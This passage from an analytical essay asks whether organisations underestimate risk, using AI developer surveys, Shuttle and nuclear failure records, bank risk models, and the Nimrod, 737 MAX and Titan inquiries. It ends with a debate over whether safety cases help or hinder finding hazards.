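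Fifteen developers also said they had limited ownership of some risks, either because another team had built the relevant component or because they considered the risk somebody else's job. One called himself "the tech guy" and said that regulatory concerns were not really his. Even if every team honestly estimates the risks it considers its own, the firm's total can be too low because it omits risks that each team leaves to another. This is related to the problem of unlisted causes in the inside view, but here somebody in the firm may know about the missing risk.

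Lee and colleagues recruited people who had already worked on the risks of their agents, so the sample may be more alert to risk than most developers. All the participants worked for one large company with its own AI ethics board. Developers at a small firm without such a board might think less about these risks, or the firm might have fewer teams that can each leave a risk for another to handle.

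### Comparing beliefs with results

Most of these studies have no outcomes to compare with people's beliefs, but a survey of company founders is an exception. Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg reported in 1988 how 2,994 entrepreneurs saw the prospects of their businesses. According to Rhee and colleagues' 2005 paper, 81% put their chance of survival above 70%, and 33% were certain of success, but fewer than 25% of businesses survived. Even if the other 19% had put their chance at zero, the founders' average estimate would have been at least 66%. So they expected at most about a third of their businesses to fail, but more than three-quarters did.

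The founders estimated their own chances directly, so the artefacts of comparative surveys can't explain the difference between their estimates and the survival rate. They were judging organisations they had created and ran. The comparison is fair only if the survival rate comes from similar businesses over the period the founders had in mind, but the difference is large enough to allow for some error.

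It is less clear why the entrepreneurs were wrong. Smith School of Business' *Entrepreneurs and risk perception is everything* attributes their low risk estimates to overconfidence and the illusion of control. It also notes that entrepreneurs tend to see less risk in a given opportunity than other people do, and don't necessarily enjoy risk more. A selection effect could produce the same pattern, since people who underestimate the risk of starting a business are more likely to start one. Founders may also have got used to sounding confident in front of investors.

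Major accidents are too rare for safety researchers to repeat this comparison with them, but researchers can ask about more frequent events. Rhee and colleagues' 2005 paper describes a study in which America Online and the National Cyber Security Alliance interviewed 329 adult computer users, then had technicians scan their computers. People had underestimated their virus infections and overestimated how often they updated their protection. A similar study of companies could ask managers what percentage of their servers lacked the latest security updates, or how many of the next 20 emergency drills would fail, and compare their answers with the actual figures. The password test in Taylor and colleagues' study came close to this design. If the researchers had asked each executive beforehand what percentage of employees would reveal a password, they could have compared those estimates with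 the result of 50 out of 50.

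## Records of estimated and actual failure rates

Comparing an organisation's estimates with its record of failures is the most direct test of whether the estimates were too low, and it is easy when failures are common. Suppose a firm estimates that 1% of its 10,000 pumps will fail this year, and 200 fail. If the pumps fail independently, a true failure rate of 1% would almost never produce that many failures, so the firm has underestimated the risk. If the firm had only 100 pumps and two failed, the observed rate would also be 2%, but a true rate of 1% would produce at least two failures 26% of the time.

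Researchers studying serious accidents usually have as little evidence as the firm with 100 pumps. Waiting for more accidents only partly helps, because engineers redesign a system after it fails, so the old failures are weaker evidence about the new version. But a few failures can be enough to reject an estimate that is wrong by a factor of a thousand.

### The Space Shuttle

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the Rogers Commission, which investigated the loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger in 1986. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, he compared estimates of the chance of losing the vehicle and crew on a flight. Working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100, and NASA's management at 1 in 100,000. Feynman pointed out that management's figure meant NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

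NASA flew 135 missions and lost two Shuttles, Challenger and, in 2003, Columbia. If every flight has the same risk *p*, the probability of losing two or more is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^135 − 135*p*(1 − *p*)^134

This is about 0.39 if the risk is 1 in 100, and about 1 in a million if it is 1 in 100,000.

The loss of Challenger was by itself strong evidence for the engineers' figure over management's. It happened on the 25th flight, and 24 safe returns followed by a loss are nearly 800 times as likely under the engineers' figure as under management's. After that one accident, someone who had been 99% sure that management rather than the engineers was right should have given the engineers' figure a probability of about 89%.

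The flights are much weaker evidence that the engineers were right. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, used what NASA had learned from 30 years of flights to calculate the actual risk at various points in the programme. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, give the result for the first flight as 1 in 12. Pearlman (2011), in *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy*, quotes a Florida Today account of the analysis that puts the risk at 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16.

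If those newspaper figures are right, the first 24 flights had only a 7% chance of all returning safely. NASA may have been lucky, or the retrospective analysis behind the figures may overstate the risk. The results of the first 25 flights fit those figures about as well as they fit the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100, so the engineers may have been roughly right or may have underestimated the risk by a factor of ten.

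The retrospective analysis also helps separate honest ignorance from other causes. Benjamin and colleagues removed from the model what NASA had learned from the two accidents. They concluded that the risk just before Challenger's last flight was about five times what a detailed analysis would have found at the time. If the true risk was 1 in 10, a careful analyst who didn't know about the most dangerous flaws would have estimated about 1 in 50. Management's figure was 10,000 times too low, so the hidden flaws explain a factor of five but not the remaining factor of 2,000.

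### Where management's figure came from

US rules required NASA to estimate the risk of a launch accident before sending up the Galileo spacecraft, which carried plutonium. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) describes the first study, in which the J. H. Wiggins Company found that other solid-fuel rockets had failed between 1 time in 59 and 1 time in 34. The committee overseeing the study decided that the Shuttle's boosters were better than these and told the company to assume a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, with 1 in 10,000 as an alternative.

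In 1983 another contractor, Teledyne, reviewed this work for the Air Force and criticised the Wiggins study for disregarding the launch data and assigning risk levels "apparently per sponsor direction". Teledyne's own analysis of the data suggested that about 1 booster in 100 would fail. But in 1985 NASA's Johnson Space Center assigned fractures of the booster's casing or joints, the kind of failure that later destroyed Challenger, to a category defined as 1 in 100,000. *Probabilistic risk analysis for the NASA space shuttle* (Paté-Cornell and Dillon, 2001) reports that NASA made analysts use its experts' opinions as data, and that the experts had no formal analysis to support that figure.

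It is hard to know how many managers believed the figure. Feynman thought they may have wanted to protect NASA's funding, or may have sincerely believed the figure because they communicated so badly with their engineers. NASA's chief engineer, Milton Silveira, seems to have done something in between, treating a target as an estimate. Five weeks after the accident, he told a congressional committee that the actual risk would be 1 in 100,000, "and that is our design objective". A retired NASA director told IEEE Spectrum that some staff had begun "to confuse desire with reality" when Congress and the White House were threatening the programme. Political pressure could therefore have lowered the risk estimate without anyone deciding to lie. The sociologist Diane Vaughan likewise blamed mistakes, not misconduct, for the decision to launch Challenger.

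The people closest to the hardware gave the highest estimates of risk for the Shuttle as a whole, although a simple theory of control would predict the lowest from them because they can do the most to make it safe. The theory could still be right if managers felt more in control than engineers did. The managers in March and Shapira's study believed they could improve the odds after taking a decision, whereas an engineer who inspects cracked turbine blades regularly sees control fail.

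Estimates for the main engines fit the theory better. Management again put the risk of failure at 1 in 100,000. Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines, said 1 in 10,000, engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center said 1 in 300, and an independent consultant said 1 or 2 in 100. Among the engineers, the manufacturer's own gave the lowest estimate and the outsider gave the highest, although Rocketdyne also had a commercial reason to be confident.

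The outsider's estimate may not have been the most accurate. In 135 flights, NASA never lost a Shuttle because of its main engines. The chance of this would have been only 7% if the risk had been 2 in 100 per flight, compared with 64% if Marshall's engineers were right. NASA kept improving the engines, so this is only a rough test of the 1986 estimates.

### Near misses and changing designs

Near misses happen more often than disasters, so an organisation can use them to detect a risk sooner. Paté-Cornell and Dillon cite work by Kaplan showing that a Bayesian analysis of the Shuttle's near misses could have revealed a much higher risk before Challenger exploded.

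NASA's officials sometimes took near misses as evidence of safety. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber O-rings that sealed the boosters' joints, in one case to a depth of a third of the ring's radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when it was cut to a depth of one radius, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the rings weren't designed to erode, so any erosion meant that something was happening that the engineers didn't understand, and it could be worse next time.

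The Federal Aviation Administration counted a cracked turbine blade as a failure, but NASA officials changed their definition to include only blades that had broken completely. Feynman noted that no engine had yet failed by NASA's definition. A reviewer who compares an estimate with a record of failures therefore needs to know who decided what counts as a failure.

After Challenger, outside contractors produced more realistic estimates for NASA. A study finished in 1988 put the risk of losing a Shuttle between launch and the release of its payload at 1 in 78. A 1995 study gave a range of 1 in 230 to 1 in 76 for a whole mission. NASA lost one Shuttle in the 110 flights after Challenger, which is consistent with all these figures.

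By 1998 a more limited analysis had put the risk at 1 in 234. At about the same time, NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the external fuel tank. According to Benjamin and colleagues, this unexpectedly led to more debris hitting the Shuttle and raised the total risk by about 80%. Columbia was later destroyed because a piece of foam had made a hole in its wing. NASA then raised its estimate, and a spokesman told The New York Times (2005) that it did so because it understood the Shuttle better. Hamlin's analysis suggests that experience alone did little to make the Shuttle safer. The risk hardly fell during the first 25 flights, and fell substantially only after accidents had revealed its main causes.

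### Nuclear reactors

Nuclear engineers usually estimate the risk of a serious accident by listing the sequences of failures that could damage a reactor's core, estimating the probability of each and adding the probabilities. They express the result per reactor-year, meaning one reactor operating for one year. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Reactor Safety Study, the first full analysis of this kind, put the risk of a core melt in an American commercial reactor at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year.

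Benjamin and colleagues compare the predicted rate with three accidents in about 15,000 reactor-years worldwide: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. That is one accident per 5,000 reactor-years, four times the prediction. *General Conclusions*, a chapter on nuclear risk by other researchers, gives a higher count of 11 core melts in 14,400 reactor-years, or about one per 1,300.

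Part of the difference comes from older and less familiar designs. In a presentation of their work on core melts, Escobar Rangel and Lévêque list accidents at gas-cooled reactors in Scotland and France, and include melts that released no radioactive material from the reactor unit. These all belong in a count of core melts. But the Reactor Safety Study made no prediction about gas-cooled reactors, so accidents at them can't show that its estimate for American reactors was wrong. The same is true of the accident at Chernobyl, where the reactor was a Soviet design.

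Fukushima, where three reactors melted down, can be counted as one accident or three. Counting all three makes sense for the average rate per reactor, but they are not three independent pieces of evidence, because the same tsunami caused them all. Rose and Sweeting discuss this problem in *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*, as well as whether the accidents that the public knows about are a random sample.

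The table shows how much these choices matter. Its last column gives the probability of at least that many melts if the risk were 1 in 20,000 and melts were independent. The figure of 4,000 American reactor-years is approximate.

| What counts | Core melts | Reactor-years | Observed rate | Probability if the estimate was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American commercial light-water reactors | 1 | 4,000 | 1 in 4,000 | 18% |
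| Three accidents worldwide | 3 | 15,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 4% |
| The same, with three melts at Fukushima | 5 | 15,000 | 1 in 3,000 | 0.1% |
| All core melts in *General Conclusions* | 11 | 14,400 | 1 in 1,300 | Less than 1 in a billion |

The observed rate is several times the estimate in every row, but the American record alone doesn't rule out the estimate. The probability in the last row is misleadingly small because it is based on the assumptions that the Fukushima meltdowns were independent and that an estimate for American reactors applies to very different reactors.

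Accident rates also depend on how an accident is defined. For *Calculating nuclear accident probabilities from empirical frequencies*, Ha-Duong and Journé (2014) had to reconstruct the record from published literature because no authoritative and complete public list exists. In five randomly chosen years, they found a 14% chance of at least one accident worldwide at level 7, the worst on the international scale for nuclear events, and a 67% chance of at least one at level 4 or above. At constant rates, there would be a level 7 accident about every 33 years and an accident at level 4 or above every four or five years. They warn that both figures are uncertain because the definition of a nuclear accident is fuzzy.

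Benjamin and colleagues explain the gap between the Reactor Safety Study's estimate and experience by arguing that only Fukushima came from a risk that the study's methods covered. At Three Mile Island, poor control-room instruments misled the operators, and at Chernobyl the operators took dangerous actions that analysts didn't model at the time. Counting only Fukushima gives one accident in 15,000 reactor-years, which is close to the study's estimate. On this reading, the analysts estimated the causes they listed fairly well but missed others, as one would expect if they took the inside view. But a single accident is little evidence that their estimates for the listed causes were accurate. The analysts also worked for a regulator and didn't operate the reactors, so their error is not an example of builders overrating their own control.

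Reactors may have become safer since then. Two of the three accidents happened in the first 4,000 reactor-years, a rate of one per 2,000 reactor-years, and the third happened in the next 11,000. But even if the risk had never changed, there would be an 18% chance of at least two of the three falling in the early period.

The estimated failure rate also depends on the statistical method. If there have been two accidents, a third raises the simple average by about half. *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?* (Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, 2012) uses a model that gives more weight to recent years, and finds that Fukushima raised the estimated risk for the following year by a factor of ten. This model allows for changes in safety over time, but a long period without accidents will make reactors look very safe until the next accident.

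Estimates for newer reactors are far lower than the 1975 figure. *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments*, a summary by the anti-nuclear group WISE, reports that the French company Areva estimated one core-damage accident in 1.6 million reactor-years for its EPR design, and that Westinghouse claimed about one in two million for its AP1000. Both companies were assessing their own designs, and the reactors have operated for too short a time to test the estimates. Westinghouse's figure would make the AP1000 400 times as safe as the worldwide average of one in 5,000. Westinghouse may have made large improvements, but a reviewer should ask which ones account for the difference.

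Bizet and Lévêque (2016), in *Bayesian and non Bayesian assessments of the risks of nuclear accidents*, illustrate how widely estimates differ for a fleet of 400 reactors. Past accidents imply a major accident every 25 years, while engineers' risk analyses imply one every 2,500 years. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2016), in *Statistically assessing of the risks of commercial nuclear energy*, argue that another major accident is much more likely than the industry believes.

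*Estimating the Frequency of Nuclear Accidents* (Raju, 2016) concludes that the accident record rules out the industry's estimates with very high confidence, even if safety standards have varied over time and between regions by any reasonable amount. Raju adds that the debate over who should pay for accidents shows that the industry has reached the same conclusion. If a supplier thinks a £100 billion accident has a yearly probability of 1 in 2 million, its expected cost is only £50,000 a year per reactor. A supplier that insists on legal protection from such a small cost may privately believe the risk is higher. But it could also be unwilling to accept even a tiny chance of bankruptcy, or unable to insure such a large loss. Its insistence on protection is therefore a reason to look for strategic misstatement, but not proof of it.

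### Banks

Borrowers default often enough for researchers to compare banks' estimates with thousands of outcomes. Under the international Basel II rules, regulators let large banks use their own models to estimate the probability that a borrower will default. A bank that reports a lower probability can hold less capital, the money from shareholders that absorbs losses. Banks therefore benefit from low estimates, particularly when they are short of capital.

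*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) found that German banks systematically under-reported the risk of their loans, and did so more when they had more to gain. A working-paper version reported that the banks' estimates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points below the actual default rates. With an error of that size, a bank that expected 100 defaults among 10,000 borrowers would see 150 to 200.

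A recession could produce a gap like this even if the banks had been honest, because it makes many borrowers default together. The model-based rules came into use in stages, so the researchers could partly allow for this by comparing loans under different rules at the same time. Loans under the model-based rules defaulted more often, even though the banks had estimated them to be less risky.

The banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests that some of their staff knew the loans were riskier. This gap between private and published estimates is what we would expect if the banks were misstating risk strategically. The loan officers who set the interest rates may have known things that the staff who built the models did not. Even so, the banks as organisations had better information than they gave the regulator.

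Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, compared the risk estimates of different banks that had jointly lent to the same borrower. Banks with less capital tended to report a lower risk of default. The relationship remained when the researchers allowed for lasting differences between banks, so it can't be explained only by some banks always being more optimistic than others. The estimates of banks with little capital were also less closely related to the interest rates on the loans. Because the banks were assessing the same borrower, their estimates can be compared without knowing which was right.

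*The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) compared banks' trading losses with the banks' own risk estimates. A bank reports an amount that it expects its daily loss to exceed only rarely, typically on 1% of days, or two or three trading days a year. When a bank's capital fell, its losses exceeded the reported amount substantially more often in the following quarter. Market turmoil might explain some of this, since it can reduce a bank's capital and make its risk model out of date. But the paper also examined a threshold in the Basel rules where the benefit of under-reporting changes abruptly, and the results further supported the explanation that banks under-report risk because they benefit from doing so.

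Perceived control is a poor explanation for these results. When a bank's capital falls, the bank doesn't gain influence over whether a company repays its loan, and its managers have no obvious reason to think it does. Managers at banks that lent to the same borrower on the same terms should also feel roughly the same control, except perhaps at the bank that arranged the loan. Misstatement is a more likely explanation, because the estimates vary with how much a bank benefits from reporting a low risk.

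Some of the staff responsible may still have been sincere. In Bénabou's theory of denial, people are more likely to ignore bad news when it would be painful to accept, and managers of a weak bank have more to fear from bad news. A bank could also try ten defensible models and submit the one that requires the least capital. Each analyst might honestly defend their own model, but the optimizer's curse would make the submitted estimate of risk too low, and a bank short of capital would have more reason to keep trying models. A regulator could check for this by asking to see the rejected models.

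### Estimates that were accurate or too high

NASA's first attempt at a full risk analysis was much too pessimistic. During the Apollo programme, it hired General Electric to estimate the chance of landing a man on the Moon and bringing him back safely. General Electric's estimate was less than 5%, according to IEEE Spectrum. NASA then attempted seven landings and succeeded in six. If the chance had been 5% each time, the probability of at least six successes would have been about 1 in 10 million. The estimate therefore fits Apollo's record even worse than management's figure for the Shuttle fits the Shuttle's record.

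Paté-Cornell and Dillon blame overestimates of mission risk on the use of cautious figures for each subsystem. Suppose a mission depends on ten subsystems, each with a 5% chance of failing. If they fail independently, the mission has about a 60% chance of success. An analyst who cautiously assumes a 25% chance of failure for each subsystem will put the mission's chance of success at under 6%.

The estimate may also have been more accurate when General Electric made it. In *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, Jones attributes Apollo's success partly to the engineers' awareness of the danger, which led them to design and operate the spacecraft with great care. If people respond to a high estimate of risk by taking more care, the actual failure rate can end up lower than the estimate.

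NASA's administrator feared that the risk estimate would do "irreparable harm" if it became public, and ended the analysis. If an organisation stops alarming analyses and keeps reassuring ones, its recorded estimates will be too optimistic, even if every analyst is honest. Jones argues that NASA accepted a dangerous design for the Shuttle because it abandoned risk analysis after Apollo.

Estimates are more likely to be accurate for systems based on older ones that have already failed many times. Benjamin and colleagues compared the early and later failure rates of several rockets. They inferred that the total risk was about ten times the risk from known causes for the first Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets, about three times for the American Atlas, and roughly equal to it for the Delta. Delta's designers had started from the Thor rocket, which failed in five of its ten launches in its first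 year, and replaced the parts that proved unreliable. These comparisons use the rockets' flight records rather than their builders' forecasts, so they show only how much risk an analyst could easily have missed.

Benjamin and colleagues suggest adding a margin to risk estimates to cover unknown causes. The size of the margin depends on the system and the organisation. It is about four times the estimated risk from known causes when a hierarchical organisation develops a new technology under significant time pressure and does not put safety ahead of cost and schedule. An estimate of 1 in 10,000 would then become 1 in 2,000. They derive the margins mainly from spaceflight, so a reviewer of another technology would need evidence that its hidden risks are of a similar size.

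## What accident inquiries found about safety cases and self-certification

A record of failures can show that an organisation underestimated a risk, but only an official inquiry can find out what people there believed at the time and who checked their work. Investigators have examined these questions for a military aircraft with a safety case, an airliner that its manufacturer helped to certify, and a submersible that no outside body had approved.

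### The Nimrod's safety case

On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after mid-air refuelling. All 14 people on board died. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, reports in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. According to extracts in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, the work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. It ended in March 2005, 18 months before the accident.

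The fire probably started when fuel reached a very hot air pipe next to one of the tanks. Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* traces the danger to design changes made in 1969, 1979 and 1989, so the safety case was a chance to find a flaw that had existed for decades. The safety case did list a fire in that part of the aircraft, but rated it improbable. It also left about 40% of its hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified".

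Haddon-Cave concluded that most of the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces his conclusion that the safety case therefore became a box-ticking exercise. They trusted the aircraft's record, which isn't quite an illusion of control. The part of the aircraft where the fire started had no fire detector or extinguisher, and nobody seems to have believed that the crew could put out a fire there.

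Thirty years without a particular kind of fire can be weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. Suppose a fleet flies 10,000 hours a year, or 300,000 hours over that period, without such a fire. This rules out a rate above about 1 in 100,000 hours with 95% confidence, but at that rate the fleet would still have about a one in ten chance of a fire every year. The record would also be weak evidence about the risk of mid-air refuelling if most of the earlier flights hadn't involved any.

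The independent check failed too. Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ had supported BAE's work without reading its reports, and that BAE had given its customer the misleading impression that the work was complete. So the people on the project probably did believe the aircraft was safe, but misstated how thoroughly it had been checked. BAE responded that the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined" (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*). But the unfinished analysis would have been a fault even if XV230 had landed safely, so uncertainty about the cause doesn't excuse it.

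### The 737 MAX and the pilots' reaction time

Crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people. On both flights, a faulty sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, and flight-control software called MCAS responded by repeatedly pushing it down.

Boeing had classified an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two steps below "catastrophic". Under Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance, a major failure may happen about once in 100,000 flight hours, whereas a catastrophic one must be rarer than about once in a billion, and no single fault may cause it. The lower classification therefore made it easier to justify letting MCAS rely on one sensor.

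The classification depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would recognise the problem and counteract it within a few seconds. In 2019 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reported that Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the movement of the tail but not the failed sensor. The test pilots therefore didn't face the confusing alarms that the accident crews did. A committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that Boeing hadn't told the FAA that one of its test pilots had needed more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had considered the result catastrophic.

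Changing an assumption like this can greatly change the risk. Suppose a fault triggers the software once in a million flight hours, and one crew in 1,000 fails to recover. The software would then cause a crash once in a billion hours. If half the crews fail to recover, it would cause one every two million hours, 500 times as often. In reality, at least three crews faced the failure on passenger flights. The one that recovered was flying the Indonesian aircraft the day before it crashed, and had help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit. Three flights are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they make it hard to believe that almost every crew would recover.

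*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) reports that Boeing told regulators that the software's success on a military tanker was sufficient evidence, although the airliner's version differed in important ways. For example, the tanker's version, unlike the airliner's, compared two sensors. Like the Nimrod's 30-year record, the tanker's record was real evidence about a slightly different system.

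Boeing employees did much of the certification work themselves, because the FAA had authorised them to act on its behalf. This arrangement is common in aviation, and its advantage is that the manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft best. But an international panel of aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's checks were adequate. After the first crash, the FAA itself estimated that, without a fix, the aircraft might have about 15 fatal accidents over the fleet's lifetime. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and the second crash happened about three months after the estimate.

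It is hard to say how much of this was honest error. Kroll and colleagues blame business pressure, and Boeing had a strong financial reason to avoid any change that would require airlines to retrain pilots in simulators. In 2021 the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion. A jury later acquitted one of the two. The deception concerned what the FAA's training experts knew about the software, so it doesn't show that the engineers who classified the hazard doubted their classification.

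### Titan's warning system

OceanGate designed, built and operated *Titan*, a submersible that took paying customers to the wreck of the *Titanic*, 3,840 metres below the surface. On 18 June 2023 the hull collapsed during a dive, killing all five people on board, including the chief executive, Stockton Rush, who was the pilot.

According to the NTSB's *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025), OceanGate originally wanted a hull that could make 10,000 dives to as deep as 6,000 metres and would fail only at 2.25 times that depth. For the hull it eventually used, a theoretical analysis predicted collapse at about 7,500 metres, nearly twice the depth of the Titanic wreck. But when OceanGate tested two one-third-scale models, one imploded at 2,800 metres, and the company stopped testing the other at 2,500 metres because it was about to fail.

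OceanGate blamed wrinkles in the carbon fibre and changed how it made the hull, but it didn't build another model to test the new method. It tested the full-size hull to a simulated 4,200 metres, only 9% deeper than the wreck, and never tested a hull of this kind to destruction. The company therefore didn't know how strong the hull was or how many dives it could survive.

OceanGate tried to address this problem with sensors that counted the sounds of tiny cracks in the hull. The system gave a yellow warning after 30 sounds in one dive and a red warning after 50, when the pilot was supposed to turn back. OceanGate expected a weakening hull to become gradually noisier, which would give it time to retire the hull. But it had chosen the thresholds using earlier hulls that were made differently. According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine transportation safety investigation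 report M23A0169*, nobody had tested whether the system would consistently give enough warning for *Titan* to reach the surface.

OceanGate relied on its belief that it could act before the hull failed, instead of knowing the hull's strength. This was an illusion of control in the sense used here. According to The Maritime Executive's *USCG Finds Glaring Failures on Sub Titan, Calling Implosion "Preventable"* (2025), the US Coast Guard's investigators strongly criticised the company's management and the submersible's design.

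There was a warning in July 2022. As *Titan* came up from its 80th dive, people inside it and in a boat nearby heard a loud bang, and some of the gauges measuring strain (how much the hull deformed) jumped at about the same time. Rush looked at the data and told his director of engineering, "Let's dive again and see what happens." *Titan* went down to the wreck twice more that month without collapsing.

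The NTSB thinks layers of the hull had separated. OceanGate had collected the evidence it needed to retire the hull, but didn't know how to interpret it. The company had plotted the strain against time, which made it difficult to compare dives. When the NTSB plotted the same data against depth, a standard way to study how a material responds to pressure, it found that the hull behaved differently near the surface on all three remaining dives that year. The crack-counting system never triggered an alert on those dives.

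By then, *Titan* had reached the wreck 13 times. If every dive had carried a 20% chance of destroying the hull, it would still have had about a 5% chance of surviving all 13. The risk probably wasn't constant, either. The Canadian investigators think that damage accumulated with each dive, so early successes may have been weak evidence that later dives were safe.

### How OceanGate lost its reviewers

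OceanGate originally intended to have *Titan* approved by a classification society, a private organisation that sets standards for ships, reviews their designs and inspects them. The company gave up this plan in 2018, and Rush told a critic that classification was too expensive and "not doable". In 2019 OceanGate argued publicly that classification could not ensure safety because it didn't properly assess how a crew operated the vessel. It is reasonable to want operations checked as well, but that is a poor reason not to have an outsider check the hull.

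Other people did try to review the design. In 2018 dozens of members of the submersible industry signed a letter warning that OceanGate's experimental approach could have consequences ranging from minor to catastrophic. They never formally sent it, but one of them discussed it with Rush. In January of that year, OceanGate's director of marine operations reported visible flaws in the carbon fibre of the first hull, and the company dismissed him within days. The first director of engineering refused to approve an expedition in 2019 after a colleague found a crack in that hull. He also lost his job, although OceanGate scrapped the hull after further tests.

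Dismissals like these can lower an organisation's estimate of risk without changing anyone's mind. Suppose that eight engineers put the risk of a fatal accident at 1% per dive and two put it at 20%, so the average is 4.8%. If those two leave, the average falls to 1%, although the submersible is just as dangerous. According to Marine Industry News' *Damning report on Titan implosion*, the Coast Guard's investigators concluded that OceanGate used dismissals, and the threat of them, to discourage staff from raising concerns.

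Public authorities didn't provide the missing oversight. OceanGate never registered *Titan* in any country or arranged for the Coast Guard to inspect it. It called its customers "mission specialists" and gave them small tasks, which the NTSB regards as an attempt to avoid the rules for passenger vessels. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Coast Guard Marine Board of Investigation releases report on Titan submersible* (2025) reports that investigators made 17 safety recommendations, some to strengthen oversight.

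Rush's own dives are strong evidence that he expected the hull to survive. Yet investigators found that he had misrepresented *Titan* as indestructible, and Courthouse News reports that they repeatedly described the company as playing down and even falsifying safety information. This is compatible with his confidence in the hull, since someone who is certain that a hull is strong may see little harm in exaggerating the evidence for it. Customers who relied on that evidence, and any employees who believed it, were still misled about the risk.

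### Do safety cases make this worse?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues that safety cases invite confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. An engineer who has to argue that a system is safe will look for reasons to think so, and will usually find some, but may give too little weight to contrary evidence or never look for it. Leveson would prefer to ask engineers how the system could cause an accident, which is the purpose of a traditional hazard analysis.

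The Nimrod case supports this argument well. In his speech *Zen and Safety Cases*, Haddon-Cave (2017) listed many faults in the military's safety cases, including "prior assumptions of safety", excessive length, obscure language and a lack of input from the people who operated the equipment. His review had recommended renaming them "risk cases". A new name might remind the writers to look for risks, but it wouldn't change who employed them or what their customer hoped to hear.

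Safety cases can also do harm by using up time. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes a "paperwork culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe and do little to make it so. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* makes the same complaint about the Nimrod, and puts the consultancy fees for a second safety case at more than £3 million. This objection would apply even if the people who write safety cases had no bias.

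Safety engineering researchers Andrew Rae and Rob Alexander use the term "probative blindness" for safety work that reassures people without being able to reveal danger. Suppose a system has a 20% chance of containing a fatal flaw. If an analysis that would find the flaw 90% of the time finds nothing, the chance falls to 2.4%. If an analysis that would find it only 10% of the time finds nothing, the chance falls only to 18%. The two analyses may produce equally long reports and make people equally confident.

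Even an engineer with no confirmation bias could have concluded that *Titan*'s hull was sound because its warning system stayed silent, without knowing that the warning system might also stay silent on a damaged hull. The remedy is to ask what the test would have shown if what is being tested were dangerous. OceanGate could have checked this by crushing a model made with the new method while the sensors recorded it.

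Defenders of safety cases reply that a clear argument is easier to attack than a pile of separate documents. The 737 MAX is a good example for them, because it was certified without a single safety case. The international panel found that Boeing had not evaluated MCAS as a complete function in the documents it submitted. In a good safety case, Boeing would have had to state openly that pilots would respond in a few seconds, even with several alarms sounding. A reviewer could then have named a defeater, such as the test pilot who took more than ten seconds, if Boeing had disclosed that result.

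In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) defend safety cases and attribute "paper safety" to doing them badly. They argue that engineers should build up a safety case from the start of development until the system's retirement, using it to identify hazards and decide how to reduce them. They point out that aircraft engines are safe because of design decisions engineers made throughout development, not just because the engines pass their tests. They also note that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases.

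The same paper criticises many proposed safety cases for frontier AI, which argue at release that a model is safe because its developer couldn't find anything wrong with it. By Rae and Alexander's standard, such an argument is only as strong as the developer's ability to find existing problems.

If defenders of safety cases attribute every failure to poor execution, no accident could count against the method, which is a weakness in their argument. The Nimrod case also shows that putting the argument in one document isn't enough. A reviewer could have found the open and unclassified hazards, but QinetiQ didn't read the reports. However, Leveson's criticism can't explain Boeing's mistake, because Boeing made it while doing the kind of hazard assessment she recommends as an alternative, though not in the way she would have wanted. The skill and independence of the analysts probably matter more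 than the format of the analysis.

A fairer test would be to give some engineers a safety case for a system with known flaws, give others the same evidence as ordinary reports, and count how many flaws each group found. Researchers could also ask one team to argue that the system was safe and another that it was dangerous, then compare what each overlooked.

### Vaughan's explanation of Challenger

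Feynman thought that NASA's managers might have deceived the government or themselves about the Shuttle's risk. In her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*, Diane Vaughan concluded instead that the people responsible had mostly followed NASA's rules, and that those rules had led them step by step to accept a dangerous design. She called this process the normalisation of deviance.

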